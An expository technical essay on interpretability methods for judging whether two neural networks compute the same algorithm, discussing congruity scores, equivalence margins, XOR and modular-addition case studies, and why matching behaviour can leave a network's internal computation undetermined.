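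Adding test questions does not solve this. If each run's score has variance σ² from training and *v* from the sample of questions, the average over *n* runs has variance (σ² + *v*)/*n* when each run gets its own questions. More questions reduce *v* but not σ². To claim that two training recipes produce the same algorithm, we therefore need several networks from each recipe, whereas to compare two particular networks we need no others, though we still need enough templates.

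The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route tokens to their MLP blocks. With a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, five of ten pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. The paper also includes a model with a different kind of router that should not match. Its 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.041 to −0.025, so it would have counted as equivalent under the paper's widest margin, 0.05.

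Known cases can help set a defensible margin. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a study of networks that choose actions, used a margin of 2%. Its controls with a true effect of zero had estimates of at most 1.44% with uncertainty included, and the weakest effect it treated as real was 5.93%. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) instead set its margin at twice a tolerance it had measured separately. For a transfer probe, the margin should be narrow enough that pairs with different algorithms fail.

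### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva (ICLR 2026) give the fullest calibration of a method for comparing algorithms. They compare two networks without first writing down what either one does.

Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a description of how a network does a task at a chosen level of detail. Any network that fits the description is an implementation of it. They call two interpretations equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. For example, "sort the list, then check it" has many implementations, with different sizes and weights. "Count the duplicates" would be equivalent to it only if the same networks fit both descriptions.

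They also call two interpretations approximately equivalent if the distance between them is below a chosen value ε. This distance is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the practical algorithm works with samples. It produces a score called congruity.

1. Make two variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. These changes should leave its method intact.
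2. Take a variant of the first network and compare its activations with those of its sibling and those of a variant of the second network. Add a point if the sibling is at least as close.
3. Do the same starting with a variant of the second network.
4. Repeat this *n* times and call the total number of points *S*. Congruity is 1 − |*S*/*n* − 1|.

To measure the distance between two sets of activations, the algorithm fits a linear map in each direction and takes the larger error.

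Suppose there are 100 rounds. If the variants of the two networks are indistinguishable, a sibling is closer about half the time. Each direction then gets about 50 points, so *S* is about 100 and congruity is about 1. If siblings are always closer, *S* is 200 and congruity is 0. With 90 points in one direction and 80 in the other, *S* is 170 and congruity is 0.3.

The formula can give a congruity of 1 even when the two groups of variants are easy to tell apart. If siblings are always closer in one direction and never in the other, *S* is again 100 and congruity is 1. This could happen if the first network's variants were nearly identical and the second's were scattered widely around them. It is therefore important to report the two directions separately.

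### Six ways to detect a permutation

Sun and Toneva tested congruity on their 600 networks for detecting permutations (lists with each number exactly once), which use six methods:

1. Sort the list, subtract neighbouring numbers and check that all the differences are equal.
2. Sort it in descending order, add each number's position to it and check that all the results are equal.
3. Sort it, interleave it with its reverse, add neighbouring numbers and check that all the sums are equal.
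4. Sort it and check that odd and even numbers alternate.
5. Check for equal numbers, add neighbouring entries and check that all the results are equal.
6. Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and check for repeats.

Each method was written in RASP, a programming language for describing what a transformer computes, and then compiled into a transformer. The variants of each transformer follow the same steps, but their weights are more ordinary. The networks have 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads, and activations of 32 to 2,048 numbers.

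Networks that used the same method had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so it can separate the two broad approaches well in this setting.

The figure of 0.43 is an average over four different sorting algorithms, so it isn't a reference value for networks with the same algorithm. It may also include comparisons of each algorithm with itself. If it does, and those comparisons score close to 1, the average between different algorithms is only about 0.24.

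What a score means depends on what counts as the same algorithm. For example, two new networks might have a congruity of 0.40. If any two sorting networks count as the same, the reference values are 0.01 and 0.43, and the rescaled score is 0.93. If the networks must also check the sorted list in the same way, the reference values are roughly 0.24 and 1, and the rescaled score falls to 0.21.

### Name completion in GPT-2 and Pythia

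For a test on ordinary language models, Sun and Toneva used indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with about 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They labeled pairs of models as same or different based on earlier studies, which had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium share a circuit for this task and that the Pythia models share a different one.

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by patching attention heads outside the circuit with activations from a sentence in which the names swap places. They compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 among one model's variants, 0.92 among the other's, and 0.13 between the two sets.

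Two pairs did not fit the pattern because their congruity was raised: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but suggest that the heads that copy the remaining name may work similarly in these models.

The family averages agree with the earlier circuit studies, but this does not show that the score detects a shared algorithm. Models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithms they use. A better test would include two models from different families that use the same algorithm, or two models from one family that use different algorithms.

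The high scores within families are also a little surprising. Two variants of one trained model share most of their computation, so we would expect them to be more like each other than like a separately trained model. A congruity of 0.92 means that, overall, they were only slightly more alike. Perhaps patching the unused heads changes the activations a lot, or perhaps the two directions cancelled out as described above. Separate figures for each direction would help show which.

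A third experiment compared GPT-2's next-word prediction with its method for identifying parts of speech. Average congruity was 0.48 across all kinds of token, but significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, which fits the idea that predicting these depends mostly on grammar. No reference pairs exist for this comparison. A score of 0.48 would be high among the permutation networks, but here it is the baseline, so reference values from one task cannot be assumed to apply to another.

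### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the similarity of activations to the distance between interpretations. They make four main assumptions:

- A small change in the circuit causes a proportionally small change in the activations.
- The two networks' outputs differ by less than some amount Δ on the task.
- The distance between implementations depends only on certain measurable quantities.
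- The activations reveal those quantities with an error below ω.

The first theorem gives an upper bound:

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + *d* + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here *d* is the distance between the two networks' activations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary. δ₁ and δ₂ measure how well linear maps can convert each layer's activations into the network's output and back. The theorem also requires at least one implementation of the second interpretation to have suitable activations in the first network's architecture.

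If all these terms are small, similar activations guarantee similar interpretations. But the bound cannot fall below κ₁ + κ₂ even when the activations match perfectly, and this sum may be large because the permutation networks vary widely by design. The δ terms may also be large, because a yes-or-no answer does not determine which sorted list produced it, so no linear map can recover a sorting network's middle layers from the answer alone.

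The second theorem gives a lower bound. If two interpretations are within ε of each other, then

ε ≥ (*d* − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (*L* + 1)

where *L* limits how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations. This should let a large difference in activations rule out a shared interpretation. But a lemma in the same paper proves that *d* is never larger than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and the bound rules nothing out.

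The third theorem concerns the central comparison in the congruity algorithm. According to the theorem, siblings will usually be closer when two interpretations differ, unless the variants of one network are very spread out or some variants of the other happen to lie close to them. This is plausible, but the formula needs another condition. Without it, one can choose a free parameter so large that both exceptions disappear, which implies that siblings are always closer, even when two networks have the same interpretation and siblings should be closer only half the time. The argument works if the distance between the interpretations is sufficiently larger than the spread within the first one.

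The case for congruity therefore rests on the experiments more than on the theorems.

### From hand-coded networks to trained ones

Hand-coded networks are useful because their algorithms are known. Each one follows a single procedure, and its program specifies which parts matter. But a trained network may combine several methods or use different ones for different questions, so a pair of trained networks could score anywhere between the two reference values.

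Variants of a trained network are also harder to make. Sun and Toneva point out that their algorithm does not need a minimal circuit, only components whose removal makes no difference. But if a network has two routes to the same answer, removing parts of both could change its method, and the variant would no longer be a fair sample.

Congruity also measures something different from a transfer probe. It uses interventions to create variants and then compares activations, whereas a probe compares how interventions change answers. Congruity's averages of 0.43 and 0.01 therefore cannot serve as reference values for a correlation between ablation effects, but a researcher could calculate new ones by running the probe on the same 600 networks.

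A useful next step would be to train ordinary networks under conditions that force them to use a particular method. The small transformers in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised table, come close to this. If the probe distinguishes same from different among both the hand-coded pairs and the trained pairs, with similar reference values, we have more reason to trust it on pairs whose methods are unknown. If the values differ, those from the trained pairs are the better guide.

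### Reading a low score

A low score can come from the test as easily as from the networks. The table lists the main possible causes, starting with the easiest to check.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| One network cannot do the task | Compare the whole networks' accuracy before any intervention |
| There are too few questions | See whether each network's profile stays the same on a second set of questions |
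| The map pairs the wrong parts | Fit the same kind of map to networks that share an algorithm |
| The networks use different methods | Test the interventions that the other method predicts will work |

The first cause makes the comparison pointless. Sun and Toneva start from the assumption that the two networks have similar outputs, since networks with very different outputs obviously differ in their interpretations. If one network gets only half the questions right, the researcher should choose an easier version of the task and prepare new questions for it.

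With too few questions, noise lowers the correlation between two profiles even if the networks work in the same way. Suppose the first network's profile correlates at 0.64 with a repeat of itself on new questions, and the second's at 0.49. The highest correlation to expect between the networks is then about √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, so a raw score of 0.55 would be almost as high as possible. Rescaling corrects for this only if the reference networks' profiles are about as noisy as the two being compared.

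A bad map is harder to distinguish from a real difference because both can lower the score. One check is to reorder the heads in a copy of the first network and see whether the fitting procedure matches each head to its original. If it fails, a low score between two separate networks is weak evidence that their methods differ. Even if it succeeds, the map may still be too restrictive for networks that store information differently. Sun and Toneva note that linear maps may describe some activations poorly. The researcher can try a more flexible map, provided that pairs with different algorithms still score low under it.

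Evidence for a real difference is strongest when the researcher can show what the second network does instead. For example, overwriting an entry of the sorted list should make a sorting network reject 3, 1, 2. A network using the sixth method replaces each number with the count of smaller ones, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1. Overwriting that 2 with a 1 creates a repeat, so this network should also reject the list. If each network rejects the list after its own patch, and the researcher cannot find a sorted list in the second network or counts in the first, the low score probably reflects two different methods.

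## Why agreement on the probe leaves the computation undetermined

Suppose two networks match as closely on the probe as pairs known to share an algorithm. It is natural to conclude that they share one too, but this does not follow:

1. A match shows that the networks respond alike to the chosen questions under the chosen interventions.
2. Networks that compute differently can also respond alike to those questions and interventions.
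3. A match therefore leaves open more than one account of how the second network computes.

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several incompatible theories, as it does here. Reference pairs reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the pairs known to be different cover only the rival methods that somebody thought of and built.

Two networks can differ on inputs that nobody tested, as the two adders do on sums with a carry, or in internal states that nobody altered. Testing more inputs can reveal the first kind of difference, but the second can stay hidden even after a researcher has tested every possible input.

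### Two ways to compute XOR

Suppose two networks both compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Network 1 computes it as (a or b) and not (a and b), while Network 2 computes it as (a and not b) or (b and not a). The table shows their intermediate values, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| a | b | Network 1: a or b | Network 1: a and b | Network 2: a and not b | Network 2: b and not a | Answer of both |
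|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks agree on all four possible input pairs, so no further test of their outputs could distinguish them. But they discard different information while computing those outputs. Network 1 has the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so those values don't indicate which input was 1. Network 2 keeps that information but has the same intermediate values for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

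Swapping an intermediate value between runs can reveal the difference. We run both networks on (1, 0) and replace one intermediate value with its value from a run on (1, 1). Replacing "a or b" in Network 1 leaves the answer at 1, because that value is 1 in both runs. Replacing "a and not b" in Network 2 changes that value from 1 to 0, and the answer becomes 0.

There are 24 such swaps, since we can choose any of four inputs for the main run, any of the other three as the source, and either of two values to replace. The networks disagree on 12 of them, whichever way we pair up their intermediate values. If we drew five swaps at random, we would miss the difference only about 2% of the time, but we could easily miss it with a handful chosen for other reasons.

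The result of the swap also depends on which values we pair. If we pair "a and b" with "a and not b" instead, the swap from (1, 1) into (1, 0) changes both answers from 1 to 0, so the networks appear to agree. Stitching would not distinguish the networks either. A linear stitch could subtract Network 1's "a and b" from its "a or b" and pass on the result as "a and not b", with 0 for the other value. Network 2's last step would then give the right answer for every input.

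Agreement on all 24 swaps would be much stronger evidence, but it would not show how each network computes the intermediate values. Making the swaps also requires knowing where those values are, which is hard to determine in a trained network, though easy in a diagram.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual standards of interpretability research single out one explanation of a trained network. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

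One experiment first searched a network for circuits and found 85 that gave only correct outputs when run without the rest of the network. It then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates so that every gate's value followed from the gates before it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. The search found 159 placements of these values with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore did not determine which algorithm the network uses.

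This can happen because a neuron's activation is a number, whereas a logic gate outputs only one of two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is a + b, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count anything above 0.5 as true, but "a and b" if we count only values above 1.5 as true.

The large totals overstate how many different algorithms there are. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits counted separately may differ by only one connection. But two algorithms that both pass are enough to leave the computation undetermined.

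The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing valid. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the larger experiment tested only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

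Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because a network with more to do has less spare capacity to support a second explanation. But size alone did not solve the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that could each do those layers' part of the task. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in them.

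Méloux and colleagues studied many explanations of one network rather than comparing two networks, but their work still bears on transfer probes. Suppose two networks pass an intervention test for one algorithm, but only the first also passes for a second algorithm. A report that they share the first algorithm would be correct by the test's standard but would miss this difference. Checking every alternative quickly becomes impractical. Even for XOR, a simpler task than most, Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas with at most three levels, using only "and", "or" and "not".

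### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is another task on which researchers can test every input, since 59 numbers form only 3,481 ordered pairs. Researchers have still disagreed since 2023 about whether networks that solve it use the same algorithm.

The dispute began with *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023), which compared two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both represented the input numbers as points on circles, but they seemed to combine the points differently.

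The clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The angles add up to 390 degrees, the same position as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie on the line through 2 and 8. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock whatever their sum. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, for example, have different sums but the same midpoint.

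The two algorithms also give different scores to a possible answer *c*:

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* = 2π*k*/59, where the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency and sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza score shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

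When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, they found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. They also erased everything except a few circles from the input representations. With three circles left, the ordinary transformer was 100% accurate, while the fixed-attention network fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate, and its accuracy dropped to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on that distance.

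### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem to both clocks and pizzas. By the exact theorem, for instance, you can identify any number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only the number 10 fits both.

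A prime number like 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so a network cannot use the exact method. But a neuron whose activation follows a wave around the circle can still raise the scores of some candidate answers more than others. Several waves with different frequencies together give one answer a clearly higher score than the rest.

The choice of frequencies matters little. The paper proves a bound on how many random frequencies are enough. For 59 numbers, the bound implies that five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer network and an odd prime number of inputs. For any nonzero frequencies, suitable weights give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

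What a network learns depends partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. A probe that removes the neurons with frequency 17 from two networks could severely impair one and have no effect on the other, even if both follow the same steps. A probe that removes one frequency group from each, whatever its frequency, might show that they match.

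The disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is partly about the word "algorithm". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, earlier researchers used it for what a group of neurons does with one frequency, while the new claim is about the whole network's strategy. The paper compares that strategy to a standard graph search method, which stays the same whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list.

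A description such as "works out the remainder of a + b" is so general that it fits every network that gets the answers right. The approximate remainder theorem is more informative because it predicts that the number of frequencies will grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The paper found this pattern in all the architectures it tested with learned input representations. Replacing neurons with fitted waves also usually preserved the network's accuracy. These results support a shared strategy, but they do not show that two networks will respond alike when someone alters a particular part.

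*On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and claims that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. It re-examined the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, the inputs to first-layer neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. It also compared where neurons were most active across hundreds of networks, and the two designs gave almost the same distribution.

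The disagreement is about facts as well as words, but both sets of measurements could be correct, because a similar shape in the first layer doesn't guarantee a similar response to erasing circles. The paper's classification also depends on how much difference it tolerates. A simpler design that keeps the two inputs separate produced a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface, instead of a disc. The paper still counts this as the same class of solution because a linear projection can flatten the torus into the disc.

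Whether the networks match therefore depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Result for clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| The overall strategy | the same, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* |
| The shape of the inputs to first-layer neurons | the same, according to *On the geometry and topology of representations* |
| The response to erasing circles | different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
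| The frequencies | can differ with the random start, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* |

### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Researchers can also disagree about a single kind of network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so a researcher can again test every pair.

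They concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Removing the predicted product from the neurons' activations destroyed performance.

Chughtai and colleagues examined networks trained on seven mathematical groups, including modular addition and several kinds of reordering. All the networks appeared to use the same algorithm, but copies trained with different random seeds used different families of matrices. They call this weak universality: networks share general principles but not the particular features and circuits.

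Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment for reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons record simple facts, such as whether object 1 is in position 5. With five objects and five positions, there are 25 such facts, which together identify the reordering. The researchers argue that most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. They could not find the matrices or their multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number.

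Both accounts also predict the same results for some interventions. Stander and colleagues reversed the signs of the two inputs' contributions to the neurons. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both and fell to 0% when they reversed either one alone. They present this as confirmation of their account, but a network that multiplies matrices should give much the same result, because (−A)(−B) = AB, whereas (−A)B = −AB, which turns the highest score into the lowest.

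A more informative intervention changed the networks' activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the account that Stander and colleagues propose, a neuron's output should show whether its input is exactly zero, but ReLU also outputs zero for negative inputs. They therefore replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only when its input is zero. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average error measure fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

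Someone who knew only the matrix account would have had little reason to try the absolute value. A fixed probe containing the sign reversals would have seemed demanding to them, but a network using either method could have passed it.

### Equal outputs with different internals

Linear networks give the simplest example of how networks with identical outputs can differ in their internal computations. Suppose two networks add the numbers *u* and *v*. The plain network has *u* in one hidden neuron and *v* in another, and it adds them. The mixed network has *u* + *v* in its first hidden neuron and *u* − *v* in its second, and it outputs the first. For *u* = 3 and *v* = 2, both networks output 5. If we set the second hidden neuron to zero in each, the plain network outputs 3, but the mixed network still outputs 5.

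The same construction works for any two-layer linear network. If W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices and G is any reversible matrix of the right size, then

W₂W₁**x** = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)**x** for every input **x**

The outputs are identical for infinitely many inputs, but the hidden activations change from W₁**x** to GW₁**x**. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks of this kind and found that they can have the same function with different representations, and similar representations with different functions. They also found that networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom, so some training conditions may narrow the range of possible internals.

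Whether the plain and mixed networks count as different depends on the alignment map. A map that pairs neurons will show a mismatch after the ablation, but a general linear map can undo G, and the networks will then match.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a non-linear example. It studies networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, so anyone can check a network's output completely by looking at the picture. Some of the networks came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others came from ordinary gradient training to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but images of what each hidden neuron computed showed very different internal organisation. The paper calls the more disorderly pattern in the gradient-trained networks a fractured entangled representation.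 Because the two groups were produced by very different methods, the contrast doesn't show how much two networks from the same training procedure would differ.

### When identical outputs do determine the network

In some cases, a network's behaviour does determine its internals. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one output and one hidden layer that uses tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. If two such networks give the same output for every input, and neither has a hidden neuron that contributes nothing or could merge with another, then the networks are identical except for the order of their hidden neurons and some reversed signs. The signs don't matter because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), so reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron leaves its contribution unchanged.

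The theorem rules out the kind of freedom that linear networks have, but its conditions are much stronger than anything a small probe can establish. "Every input" means every combination of real numbers, not every item on a finite list. The two XOR methods show why this matters. We can write them for ordinary numbers as

Network 1: *a* + *b* − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

Network 2: max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

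Both formulas give the right answer when the inputs are 0 or 1. When both inputs are 0.5, Network 1 outputs 1 and Network 2 outputs 0. These networks don't use tanh, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but they show how unusual inputs can reveal that two networks use different methods, without intervening inside either one. This option is limited in language models, because no text lies halfway between two words. A researcher could blend the activations for two words, but that would mean intervening inside the network.

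The agreement must also be exact to determine the computation. If a hidden tanh neuron has an output weight of 0.001, it can change the output by at most 0.001, whatever it computes. Two networks can therefore agree almost perfectly while such neurons compute different functions.

Trained networks rarely meet the condition of having no spare neurons either. Shi and colleagues found that even extracted circuits often contain parts that can be removed with little effect. The theorem also covers only one hidden layer, whereas a transformer has many layers and attention. A match on 200 questions falls far short of these conditions.

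### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

One response to underdetermination is to set stricter standards for explanations. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that an account should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, or to give a causal reason for leaving some out. A small probe usually tests only the matched parts, so meeting this standard would also require evidence that the remaining parts make no relevant difference.

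A more pragmatic response is that the explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they use different terms but make identical predictions. In interpretability, critics of one method for locating variables objected that its interventions might work through normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

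This position is reasonable for many practical purposes, since someone who only needs the answers can use either XOR network and ignore how it works. But it replaces the claim that the networks compute alike with the claim that what works on one will work on the other, and this second claim needs its own evidence. For example, predicting the answers of one of the 100 BERT copies from those of another would have worked well until the questions changed to ones that expose a shortcut.

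Control is more demanding than prediction because an edit can put a network into states that no ordinary question produces. If an engineer fixes the second intermediate value at 0 in both XOR networks, Network 1 computes "a or b", while Network 2 computes "a and not b". The networks agreed on every input before the edit, but now they disagree whenever b is 1. Anyone who plans to develop an edit on one network and apply it to another therefore has to test that kind of edit on questions like those the edited network will face.
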